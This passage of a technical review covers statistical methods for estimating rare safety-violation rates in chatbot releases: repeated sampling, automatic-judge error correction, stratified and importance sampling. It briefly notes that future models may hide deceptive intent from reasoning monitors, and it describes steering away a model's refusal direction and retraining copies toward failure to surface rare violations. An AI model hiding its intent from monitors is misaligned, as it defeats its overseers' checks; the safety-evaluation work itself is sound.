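If a prompt costs as much as 100 responses, this gives 10 responses per prompt at $r = 0.5$ and about 100 at $r = 0.01$. A company with a large store of real conversations pays almost nothing for each prompt, so it has little reason to use any of them more than once.

Miller works out an example for an ordinary benchmark where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Sampling two answers to each question instead of one reduces the variance of the score by a third, and sampling four halves it. More repeats can never reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest of the variance comes from the choice of questions. Doubling the number of questions instead would halve the variance.

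He also advises against reducing this variation by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. At a temperature of zero, the model in principle always picks the most probable word. If a violation depends on a word that the model normally picks 1% of the time, the test would miss the violation even though it can still happen in the product.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, argues for testing each prompt repeatedly. He borrowed the idea from engineers who subject electronic parts to heat and vibration to expose weaknesses quickly. He gave four models 90 prompts from 18 categories of risk, first with three responses per prompt and then with up to 100. For every model, fewer prompts showed no failures in the longer test. This is expected, because a prompt that fails 2%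 of the time has a 94% chance of producing three clean responses but only a 13% chance of producing 100.

Broadwater's comparison of average scores is less convincing. In the short test, Gemma 3N and GPT-OSS-20B had almost equal safety scores, 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. In the long test, their failure rates were 19.5% and 7.8%. He attributes the difference to repeated sampling, but the expected average score is the same with three responses per prompt as with 100. On his scoring scale, Gemma's results in the long test correspond to a score of about 0.88, and chance is very unlikely to explain the drop from 0.978. The scoring or some other condition probably differed between the two tests.

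His estimates settled after about 20 to 50 responses per prompt. That is a reasonable guide for failure rates of several percent, but 50 responses to a prompt that fails 1 time in 10,000 will nearly always contain no failures. The number of prompts also limits what such a test can show. If all 9,000 responses from one model had been free of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would have been 3/90, or 3.3%, counting by prompt, compared with 0.033% if the responses were independent.

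*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on how strongly failures cluster. The study tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into 136 families of one original and three variations. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. To pass a family, a model must answer all four questions correctly on each of four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. The same five models passed 85.8% of families on average.

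*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did best, getting 97.8% of individual answers right and passing 92.4% of families. If its errors were independent, it would have passed only $0.978^{16}$, or 70%, of families. Its errors were therefore concentrated in a few families, and it averaged about 4.6 wrong answers out of 16 in each family it failed. A beta-binomial model that reproduces both figures has a within-family correlation of about 0.47. If Astra instead errs at one fixed rate in some families and never in the rest, the correlation is about 0.27.

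So 0.5 is a plausible value for $r$, at least for these questions. They measure mistakes rather than broken safety rules, and 73% of all wrong answers came from misreading images, which would make related questions fail together. The team also kept only original questions that at least one of five models had answered wrongly in four attempts. Violations in ordinary use may cluster more or less. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the team calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly redrawing whole families from the results. That method handles the clusters correctly when there are errors, but like Miller's formula, it gives an interval of zero width when there are none.

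Some newer methods select which prompts to repeat while the test is running. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) chooses the next prompt based on how uncertain the results are and needs fewer samples than repeating every prompt equally. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) adds responses until the range of uncertainty is narrow enough, and *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) stops repeating a prompt once the model's behaviour on it looks consistent. These rules save effort on common outcomes, but they can stop too early for rare ones. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has an 82% chance of producing no failures in 20 responses, which would make it look consistent. Extra repeats also can't reduce the uncertainty about prompts that aren't in the test.

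When a developer compares two models, Miller recommends giving both the same prompts and analysing the difference between their results on each one. Prompts that are difficult for one model are often difficult for the other, so this cancels out much of the variation between prompts.

### When one fault affects everyone

After release, all of a service's conversations can form a single cluster. Chatbot developers usually put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before every conversation. A faulty edit to this prompt, a broken filter, or a bad software update can raise the violation rate for all users at once.

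Suppose a model normally has a violation rate of 1 in 10 million, but on one day in 1,000 a faulty system prompt raises the rate to 1 in 10,000. The long-run average is 2 in 10 million, or about 525 violations a day at ChatGPT's published daily volume of 2,627 million messages. A normal day has about 263 violations and a day with the fault has about 263,000, so days with the fault account for half of all violations. About two years in three contain no day with the fault, and the observed rate in those years is half the long-run average.

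In this example, the correlation between two responses on the same day is only about 0.00005, but each day's cluster contains 2,627 million responses, so the design effect is about 131,000. The standard deviation of the daily violation count is about 8,300 with the shared fault, compared with about 23 if violations were independent.

Broadwater multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to predict the number of failures. This gives the right average even when failures are correlated, if the estimated rate also covers periods when the service is faulty. He acknowledges that shared problems in the service could make responses fail together, which would lead him to understate the uncertainty, but his model leaves such failures out.

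Bursts also lower the chance of seeing any failure. At a rate of 1 in 10 billion, the same volume produces about 96 violations a year on average. A year without one is practically impossible if violations are independent, but about 38% of years have none if they come in bursts of 100.

A pre-release test normally uses one system prompt and one version of the software. For faults in these shared parts, the whole test is a single cluster, however many conversations it contains. The developer has to estimate separately how often such faults occur, how far they raise the violation rate and how long they last. In the example, finding and reversing the faulty edit within an hour would reduce the burst from 263,000 violations to about 11,000.

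## How do the judge's mistakes change a rare rate?

An automatic judge can label a million responses cheaply, but it will not always agree with careful human reviewers. Here, a violation is a response that careful reviewers would say breaks the rule, and a flag is the judge's label that a response breaks it. The judge's sensitivity, $s$, is the share of violations that it flags. Its false-positive rate, $f$, is the share of non-violations that it flags.

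### When most flags are false

If the true violation rate is $p$, the rate at which the judge flags responses is

$$p_{\text{obs}} = s\,p + f(1 - p)$$

Suppose the true rate is 1 in 100,000, the judge's sensitivity is 90% and its false-positive rate is 0.1%. A million responses then contain 10 violations, of which the judge flags 9. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless responses. The observed rate is about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the true rate, and fewer than 1 flag in 100 is a real violation. The table applies the same judge to other rates.

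| True violations per 100,000 | Flags per 100,000 | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 999 | 90% |
| 100 | 190 | 47% |
| 10 | 109 | 8% |
| 1 | 101 | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.09% |

In the first row, the misses and false flags almost cancel. A developer who validated the judge on a sample with 1% violations would find that it counted almost the right number, but would overstate the rate a hundredfold if they used the same judge where the true rate was 1 in 100,000.

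For rare violations, false positives distort the measured rate far more than misses do. In the example, perfect sensitivity would add only one flag per million responses, while halving the false-positive rate would remove 500. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest measures the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. Pinterest tunes its judge's instructions to minimise false positives while keeping sensitivity acceptably high.

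Validation sets usually contain many violations, so they can hide how much false flags inflate a rare rate. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how well language models judge responses against human rights standards, one judge's misses outnumbered its false flags by up to 20 to 1. *SARSteer* (2025) found the opposite with a safety judge, which wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe responses and missed 3 of 186 unsafe ones. Neither ratio would hold in ordinary use, where violations are much rarer. For example, a judge that misses 20% of violations and flags 1% of harmless responses makes 20 misses per false flag on a test with equal numbers of each. In a million responses with 10 violations, the same judge would miss 2 violations and wrongly flag about 10,000 harmless responses.

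### Subtracting the false flags

If the developer knows both error rates, solving the equation for $p$ gives the true rate:

$$p = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - f}{s - f}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). In the example, subtracting 0.1% from 0.1009% and dividing by 0.899 recovers the rate of 1 in 100,000.

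The correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in $f$, the share of harmless responses that the judge flags, can greatly change the result. The developer has to estimate $f$ from responses that people have labelled as harmless. With 10,000 such responses, the judge should flag about 10. If it flags 9, the corrected rate is 12 per 100,000, twelve times the true rate. If it flags 11, the corrected rate is −10 per 100,000. Chance alone typically moves the count by about three.

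Dobi and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected estimate:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p_{\text{obs}}) + p^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat s) + (1-p)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat f)}{(s-f)^2}$$

When $p$ is tiny, uncertainty about sensitivity hardly matters, but uncertainty about the false-positive rate counts almost in full. Running the judge on more responses reduces only the first term. To measure the example's rate with a 10% relative error, people would have to label about 1.2 billion harmless responses. They could reach the same precision without a judge by labelling 10 million random responses.

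The same problem can affect much higher rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. The judge wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, or 3.2%, so the study set the corrected rate to zero wherever the observed rate was below 3.2%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated the false-positive rate for one catalogue from three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

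A Covid-19 study in Santa Clara County, California, shows how much a small change in $f$ can matter. Of 3,330 people, 50 tested positive for antibodies, or 1.5%, and the test's estimated false-positive rate was about 0.5%. If the true false-positive rate had been 1.5%, every positive could have been false. The study's revised range for the infection rate was 0.7% to 1.8%. According to *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020), that range holds only if the false-positive rate was close to its estimate. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) treated the test's error rates as uncertain and got a range of 0.09% to 3.51%.

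### Violations that leave no flag

If a test produces no flags at all, false positives are not a concern, but misses are. The chance that $n$ responses produce no flags is at most $(1 - sp)^n$, so the 95% upper limit on the violation rate rises from $3/n$ to

$$p \approx \frac{3}{s\,n}$$

A judge that misses 30% of violations has a sensitivity of 0.7. If it flags none of $n$ responses, the upper limit on the violation rate is $3/(0.7n)$, or about $4.3/n$. For 300,000 responses, that limit is 1 in 70,000, compared with 1 in 100,000 for a judge that misses nothing.

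This calculation assumes the sensitivity is known exactly. If the 70% comes from a judge that caught 7 of 10 known violations, the true sensitivity could be as low as 35%. Allowing a 2.5% chance of error for the sensitivity and another 2.5% for the test raises the limit to about $10.6/n$. The known violations also need to resemble those the new model would produce. If they come from the judge's own earlier flags, they leave out the kinds it misses and make its sensitivity look too high.

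A judge's sensitivity can also change with how the tested model writes. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing the style of responses raised some safety judges' miss rates by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. OpenAI's judges look for deception in the tested model's reasoning, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intent. The same judge would then miss more violations.

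If the judge misses every violation of some kind, its sensitivity to that kind is zero, and a test with no flags puts no upper limit on the rate of such violations. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studies a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in that batch. Zhang and colleagues point out that the Rogan–Gladen correction can't recover a rate from zero flags.

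The cause was mostly the design of the judging procedure. In a set of 220 conversations, the underlying language model flagged a suspected fault in 125. But it could give scores only for understanding the customer's intent, matching the brand's tone and personalising the service. It recorded 113 of 114 notes about order confirmation or basket contents as tone problems. The gate did not use these scores, and failed a conversation only if the system stopped responding or broke a fixed check. A developer therefore has to measure the sensitivity of the whole procedure, including the step that turns a judge's comment into a counted violation.

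### What human reviewers can repair

People can remove most false positives by reviewing every flag, without estimating $f$. In the first example, they would read 1,009 responses instead of a million and find the 9 real violations. There can be far less to read if the judge rarely flags anything. Williams and colleagues' judge flagged GPT-5.4 for self-harm 3.7 times per 100,000 responses, or about 26 times in 700,000. Its false-positive rate on that traffic was therefore probably well below 0.1%, but someone would have to read the flagged responses to find out how many of the 26 were real violations.

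Reviewers make mistakes too. If a reviewer wrongly confirmed 1% of the 1,000 false flags in the example, the 10 false confirmations would outnumber the 9 real violations. Requiring a majority of three reviewers would cut the expected number of false confirmations to 0.3, if their mistakes were independent, but would triple the cost. In one of Pinterest's policy areas, a majority vote of three reviewers had a false-positive rate 1.9 percentage points lower than a single reviewer's. Reviewers should also not know what the judge decided. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the judge's verdict on its labelling form and acknowledges that this could have influenced the labels. Mixing unflagged responses with the flagged ones helps to hide the judge's decisions from reviewers.

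If people review only the responses a judge flags, they can't measure how many failures it misses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels only for responses that a first judge had flagged, because labelling the rest would have exhausted the budget. It found that other safety judges often did little better than chance on these responses. That is a warning about disputed cases, but it doesn't give the judges' error rates in ordinary use. Walter's *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited to Positive Results* describes the same gap in medicine, where doctors usually run the confirming test only on patients who have tested positive.

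A random audit of unflagged responses can reveal violations the judge missed, but it takes many human labels when misses are rare. If reviewers find no violations in 10,000 unflagged responses, the upper limit on missed violations is 30 per 100,000. Showing that misses add less than 1 per 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean human labels, as many as a test without an automatic judge would need. A small audit is still worth doing because it can show that the judge overlooks a common kind of violation.

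Two-stage sampling concentrates the audit where misses are most likely. First, an automatic system scores every response for risk. People then review every flagged response, along with perhaps 1 in 10 of the 10,000 most suspicious unflagged responses and 1 in 1,000 of the rest. In the example, this takes about 3,000 human labels. Each violation found counts as 1, 10 or 1,000 violations in the estimate, depending on its group's chance of selection.

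The estimate is right on average even if the risk scores are poor, provided that every response has a known chance of selection and the reviewers are accurate. But one violation from the last group would add 100 per 100,000 to the estimated rate. Most samples would contain no such violation and give a slightly low estimate, while a few would contain one and give an estimate that is far too high.

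Pinterest also uses risk scores to choose what to label, though its judge is a language model. Over a year of daily use, this made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the labelled samples as in samples chosen by number of views alone. People check a random part of each sample, so the judge's measured error rates reflect the same content as the violation rate.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines many automatic labels with a smaller random sample that both people and the judge have labelled. It estimates the judge's average error in the smaller sample and subtracts it from the observed rate:

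$$\hat p = \hat p_{\text{obs}} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat y_j - y_j)$$

Here $m$ is the number of responses with both labels, $\hat y_j$ is the judge's label and $y_j$ is the human label. Each label is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples this estimate varies less than the Rogan–Gladen estimate.

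For rare violations, the corrected estimate can still be less precise than one that ignores the judge. With 10,000 human labels in the first example, its standard error would be about 32 per 100,000, even with unlimited automatic labels, compared with about 3 per 100,000 using only the human labels. The number of false flags varies more from sample to sample than the number of violations does, so subtracting the average false-flag rate adds noise.

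An improved version, PPI++, avoids this by weighting the judge's labels according to how useful they are. In the example, the best weight is about 0.009, which reduces the variance by 0.8% compared with the human-only estimate. If the false-positive rate were 1 in a million, the reduction would be 81%. The method can therefore save a lot of human work, but only when most flags are real failures.

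### Have studies tested the corrections on rare violations?

Published tests of these corrections mostly cover common outcomes. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) simulated a judge that correctly labelled 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, using 1,000 test answers and 200 human-labelled ones. Their corrected 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, while uncorrected intervals almost always missed it. But they varied the accuracy in steps of 5 percentage points, so they tested no failure rate between zero and 5%.

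They also estimated how often people preferred each of six models' responses in Chatbot Arena, where users compare two anonymous models. The intervals contained the true rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. None of the seven judges they examined on this task was accurate enough for the correction to beat the same number of human labels used alone. By their formula, if the violation rate were 1 in 100,000, a judge with 90% sensitivity would need a false-positive rate below about 1 in 140,000 for the correction to beat those labels.

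Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. The test uses a stricter passing threshold to allow for uncertainty in both of the judge's error rates. Their main example has a limit of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 automatic ones. They warn that the method's approximations may be less accurate for rare failures. Estimating sensitivity also requires violations, and at a rate of 1 in 100,000, 100 random responses have only a 0.1% chance of containing even one.

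Of these studies, the one by Dobi and colleagues examines the lowest violation rates. They analysed the effect of judging errors at a violation rate of 0.1% and simulated content with a rate of about 0.5%; Pinterest keeps its real rates confidential. Even 0.1% is a hundred times higher than 1 in 100,000, so none of these studies shows that a correction gives reliable intervals for the rates that matter most in a large chatbot release.

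### The same judge before and after release

Using the same judge before and after release, as OpenAI's deployment simulation does, makes the two rates comparable, but both can still be wrong. If the judge misses 30% of violations both times, both rates are 30% too low and the forecast still looks accurate.

False flags can also hide a change. With the judge from the first example, suppose the true rate is 1 in 100,000 in the simulation but 2 in 100,000 in real use. The judge would flag 100.9 per 100,000 in the simulation and 101.8 after release, so the forecast would look almost perfect although the true rate had doubled. Williams and colleagues measure most of their errors as ratios, so a constant rate of false flags would make their forecasts look more accurate than they were. Subtracting one observed rate from the other cancels the false flags, but the remaining difference may be too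 small to distinguish from chance.

Comparing two models is riskier, because the same judge may be better at judging one than the other. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured a judge's quality as its sensitivity minus its false-positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for random guessing. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. In one comparison, correcting both models' results with the same error rates gave a confident but wrong answer about which model was more accurate. A developer therefore needs human labels for each model before concluding from a drop in flags that violations have become less common.

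Replacing the judge creates a similar problem. In one Pinterest policy area, Gemini 3.1 Pro's sensitivity was 18 percentage points higher than Claude Opus 4.6's. A developer who switches judges can also run the new one on the old responses. OpenAI did this after changing its judges, recalculating GPT-5's results on difficult prompts so that they could be compared with later models'.

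## How can rare failures be estimated from fewer samples?

Plain Monte Carlo needs about 100 violations to measure a rate with a relative error of 10%, so a rate of 1 in 10 million takes about a billion responses. Nearly all of those responses are harmless and add little information. Other methods sample more heavily where violations are common, then correct the estimate for the uneven sampling. On small models, some have estimated rates near 1 in a billion to within about a factor of ten or twenty, using only hundreds or thousands of samples. However, these methods can miss a whole kind of violation even when the estimated error is small.

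### Stratified sampling

Stratified sampling divides the deployment distribution into groups, called strata, and tests each one separately. If stratum $h$ makes up a share $W_h$ of real prompts, and $k_h$ of its $n_h$ test responses are violations, the estimated violation rate is

$$\hat p = \sum_h W_h\,\frac{k_h}{n_h}$$

The shares $W_h$ restore the proportions of real use, so the developer can test a rare stratum heavily without inflating the estimate.

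Suppose again that 0.01% of prompts are jailbreaks, which produce a violation 1 time in 100. Another 0.99% involve a sensitive subject and produce a violation 1 time in 100,000, and the rest never produce one. The overall violation rate is about 1.1 per million. If the developer tests 100,000 jailbreaks and 100,000 sensitive prompts, about 1,000 of the jailbreaks and 1 of the sensitive prompts will produce violations. The estimate then has a relative error of about 9%. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 100 million responses to be as accurate.

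The variance of the stratified estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}$$

where $p_h$ is the violation rate within stratum $h$. For a fixed total, the variance is lowest when $n_h$ is proportional to $W_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$. In the example, the developer should test about three times as many sensitive prompts as jailbreaks, and would then need 158,000 responses instead of 200,000.

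Most of the saving comes from not testing the other 99% of prompts, which is safe only if they never fail. Even if the developer tests a million of them and finds no violations, they could still add up to 3 per million to the overall rate under the rule of three, almost three times the whole estimate. Sorting errors can also make the estimate too low. If the program that sorts real prompts misses half the jailbreaks, those jailbreaks end up in the untested stratum, and the estimate falls from 1.1 to 0.6 per million.

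### Importance sampling

Importance sampling changes the chance of every individual case instead of the sizes of a few groups. Let $P(y)$ be the probability of case $y$ in real use, where a case can be a prompt or a response, and let $v(y)$ be 1 if it is a violation and 0 otherwise. The tester draws cases from another distribution, $Q$, in which violations are more common. Multiplying and dividing by $Q(y)$ leaves the rate unchanged:

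$$p=\sum_y P(y)\,v(y)=\sum_y Q(y)\,\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\,v(y)$$

The last sum is an average over draws from $Q$, so the tester can estimate it from $n$ such draws:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(y_i)\,v(y_i),\qquad w(y)=\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

A violation that is a thousand times as likely under $Q$ as under $P$ counts as a thousandth of a violation. This weighting makes the estimate unbiased, meaning right on average over repeated tests, as long as every violation that can occur under $P$ can also occur under $Q$.

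Suppose a model gives a forbidden answer 1 time in 10,000, and an altered version gives the same answer half the time. Each forbidden answer from the altered version has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If 100 of 200 responses from the altered version are the forbidden answer, the estimate is 100 × 0.0002/200, or 1 in 10,000. Two hundred responses from the original model would have a 98% chance of containing no forbidden answer.

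The estimate's precision depends on two things. One is the share of draws from $Q$ that are violations, $q$. The other is how unequal the violations' weights are, which we can measure by their standard deviation divided by their mean, $C$. The relative error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1+C^2}{q}-1\right)}$$

The true rate $p$ doesn't appear in this formula, so with a good $Q$, estimating a rate of 1 in a billion can take no more draws than estimating a rate of 1 in a thousand. With $q$ at one half and equal weights, 100 draws give a relative error of 10%. If the weights vary so much that $C$ is 3, the same precision takes 1,900 draws, and if $C$ is 10, it takes 20,100. A perfect $Q$ would produce only violations, in the same proportions as real use, and the error would be zero, but building it would require already knowing $p$.

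Equal weights are hard to achieve with language models because the weight of a response is the product of one ratio per word. If the original model makes each of 100 words 5% more likely than the proposal model does, the weight is $1.05^{100}$, or about 130.

### Searching for rare prompts

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) applied importance sampling to prompts. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and made each always choose its most probable next word, so that only the prompt was random. They assembled prompts from independently drawn words or word fragments, and defined eight kinds, including strings of hexadecimal digits, Python code fragments and random English words. A "failure" occurred when the model chose one particular target word as its next word.

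To measure the true rates, they ran each model on $2^{32}$ (4.3 billion) random prompts of each kind. They then chose 256 target words with rates between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method only $2^{16}$ (65,536) runs of the model. That many random prompts would produce an average of 0.66 hits at the highest of these rates and 0.00007 at the lowest. The measured rates are uncertain at the low end, because a rate of 1 in a billion gives only about four hits in 4.3 billion prompts.

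Wu and Hilton tested two versions of importance sampling. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling uses the model's gradients, which show how a small change in the prompt would change the output, to find the words that most increase the target's score in each position. It makes those words more common but still draws each position independently, so it can miss combinations that matter only together. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling scores the whole prompt $x$ and draws from

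$$Q(x)\propto P(x)\,e^{M_t(x)/T}$$

where $M_t(x)$ is the model's score for the target word and $T$ controls how strongly the method favours high scores. It moves through the possible prompts by replacing one word at a time, a step adapted from an automated method for writing jailbreaks. The independent method worked better on the smaller models and Metropolis–Hastings on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to interactions between words.

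They compared these with two methods that don't have to find a failing prompt. Both run the model on ordinary prompts, fit a distribution to its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) or its output scores, and calculate how often that distribution would produce the target. The better method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, so it can make 4.3 billion artificial samples from 65,536 real ones. The calculation treats the parts as independent, although uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

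Importance sampling was more accurate than either of these methods, but Wu and Hilton are still interested in activations because failures can be practically impossible to find even when their rate is easy to estimate. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a function designed so that nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output. A search would not find a failing prompt, but treating the output as random would give the probability of a failure. A search might also not find the secret password that makes a model misbehave, though it might not be possible to estimate the failure rate from the model's activations on ordinary prompts either.

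The experiments differ greatly from a chatbot release. Real prompts aren't strings of independent words, and a developer could block a single forbidden word. The same calculation still works with any method of finding bad prompts, as long as the tester can compute how likely each prompt is under both distributions.

### Scoring an estimate of zero

When a search finds no failing prompt, importance sampling returns an estimate of zero. This makes it hard to compare methods fairly. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $\hat p$ of a true rate $p$ with the Itakura–Saito loss:

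$$\frac{p}{\hat p}-\ln\frac{p}{\hat p}-1$$

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. To avoid infinite penalties, they adjusted each method's results with a fitted formula that included a small positive constant. Parulekar and Liu object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) that fitting the formula requires the true rates, which a developer testing a new model would not have.

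Their own loss stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate:

$$\int_p^{\hat p}(t-p)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the result finite. At $\alpha = 1.5$, the loss is about the same whether an estimate is too high or too low by a given factor, and at $\alpha = 2$ it is almost the Itakura–Saito loss. The results are also weighted so that very rare targets count as much as more common ones.

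Parulekar and Liu used Wu and Hilton's models and prompts and found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest targets. Quadratic Logit Decomposition avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets. They added a method that searches among activations instead of prompts. It had less bias, but its errors varied more from target to target. When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates equally, the new method was the best on the one-layer and four-layer models and about equal to Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates much more heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better because it tended to overestimate.

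Before a release, underestimating the failure rate is usually more dangerous than overestimating it, which favours a method that errs on the high side. But a developer can't use a method that overestimates every very low rate to show that a safe model is safe, so the developer also needs to know how much the method usually overestimates.

### Drawing responses from a less safe model

A real chatbot can respond to the same prompt with a refusal or a violation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of failure for each prompt. They first sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, and compared them with one "greedy" response, for which the model always chose its most probable next word. None of the requests used a jailbreak.

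| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repeated sampling also changed the models' ranking. Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer of the requests than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but more after about 1,000 responses per request.

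Some of the increase could come from the automatic judge. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 harmless response in 10,000, 63% of requests would show at least one "harmful" response even if the model never gave one. The low result for Olmo suggests the judge's errors were less common than that on Olmo's responses, but they could be more common on another model's.

To avoid sampling thousands of responses to every prompt, Angell and colleagues built a proposal model by steering the original model's activations. They ran the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and the difference between the average activations for the two sets gave them a direction associated with refusing. Removing part of each activation that lies along this direction makes the model refuse less often.

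Strong steering produces more violations, but it also makes the proposal model's wording less like the original's, so the weights become more unequal. Angell and colleagues used two techniques to limit this. Mixing blends the two models' probabilities for each word. If the original model has a share $\alpha$ in the blend, no word's ratio can exceed $1/\alpha$. Switching uses the steered model only for the start of the response and the original model for the rest. The later words then have a ratio of exactly 1, so only the opening affects the weight. The team chose the steering strength, the blend and the switching point with an automatic search on a tenth of the requests, then used those settings for all of them.

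The estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary responses while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a violation probability of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary responses would have a 95% chance of containing no violations.

That comparison left out every request that produced no violation in the 10,000 ordinary responses, including about a quarter of the requests for Llama-3.1-8B and four-fifths for Olmo. The method's accuracy is therefore untested on the rarest failures, where a developer would most want to use it. The comparison is also unreliable for requests that produced only a few violations. A request with a true probability of 1 in 100,000 has a 9.5% chance of producing a violation in 10,000 responses, and when it does, direct counting gives an estimate of at least 1 in 10,000, which is at least ten times the true value.

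Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, checked much lower probabilities. They point out that steering needs examples of the failure, which are hard to collect if it almost never happens. Their method instead retrains a copy of the model to make the failure more likely, guided by a score that rises as the model gets closer to failing. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original and grows stronger when the weights become too unequal.

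They tested it on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma 2 (about 2.6 billion), using more than 300 artificial events whose probabilities they could establish independently. Some of these probabilities were as low as 1 in a billion. For one family of events, which depended on whether particular words appeared, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain Monte Carlo at probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, even counting the computation used to train the copy. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability on average. That is precise enough to distinguish 1 in a million from 1 in a billion, but not to detect whether an update has halved a failure rate.

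### From one prompt to a violation rate

The probability of a harmful response to one prompt is a poor predictor of the probability for similar prompts. Angell and colleagues asked another model, Grok-3, to reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each without trying to break the safeguards. The rewording often changed the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability rose from about 1 in 8 million for the original wording to 28% for the most harmful rewording.

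Ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates often produced harmful responses. The very low estimates for the original requests were not checked this way, so the size of the largest shifts is less certain. But even if the other 25 versions of this request never produced a harmful response, the average over all 26 would be about 1%, and testing only the original wording would have missed nearly all of that risk.

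Estimating the violation rate therefore takes many prompts as well as a good way of sampling responses. In the example with 0.01% jailbreaks, suppose the developer drew prompts at random and learned the exact failure probability of each one. Measuring the violation rate with a 10% relative error would still take about 830,000 prompts, because so few of them would be jailbreaks. At 1,000 samples per prompt, the number that Angell and colleagues used for most estimates, this would take 830 million responses, compared with about 91 million for plain Monte Carlo.

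Drawing one weighted response per prompt requires far fewer responses. If the proposal model produced a violation on half of the prompts that can cause one, with equal weights for each prompt, about 1.7 million responses would be enough. Stratifying the prompts as well would reduce that number much further. Angell and colleagues describe estimating over a realistic mix of prompts as a valuable next step, but their experiments used fixed sets.

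### Splitting promising responses

Splitting methods leave the model unchanged and use more of the budget on responses that seem to be heading towards a violation. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a splitting method from molecular simulations. The method starts many responses to one prompt and gives them equal weights that add up to 1. At regular checkpoints, it pauses the responses, groups them by how likely they seem to lead to a violation, copies some from the small groups and drops some from the large ones. Each group keeps its total weight, which its members then share equally.

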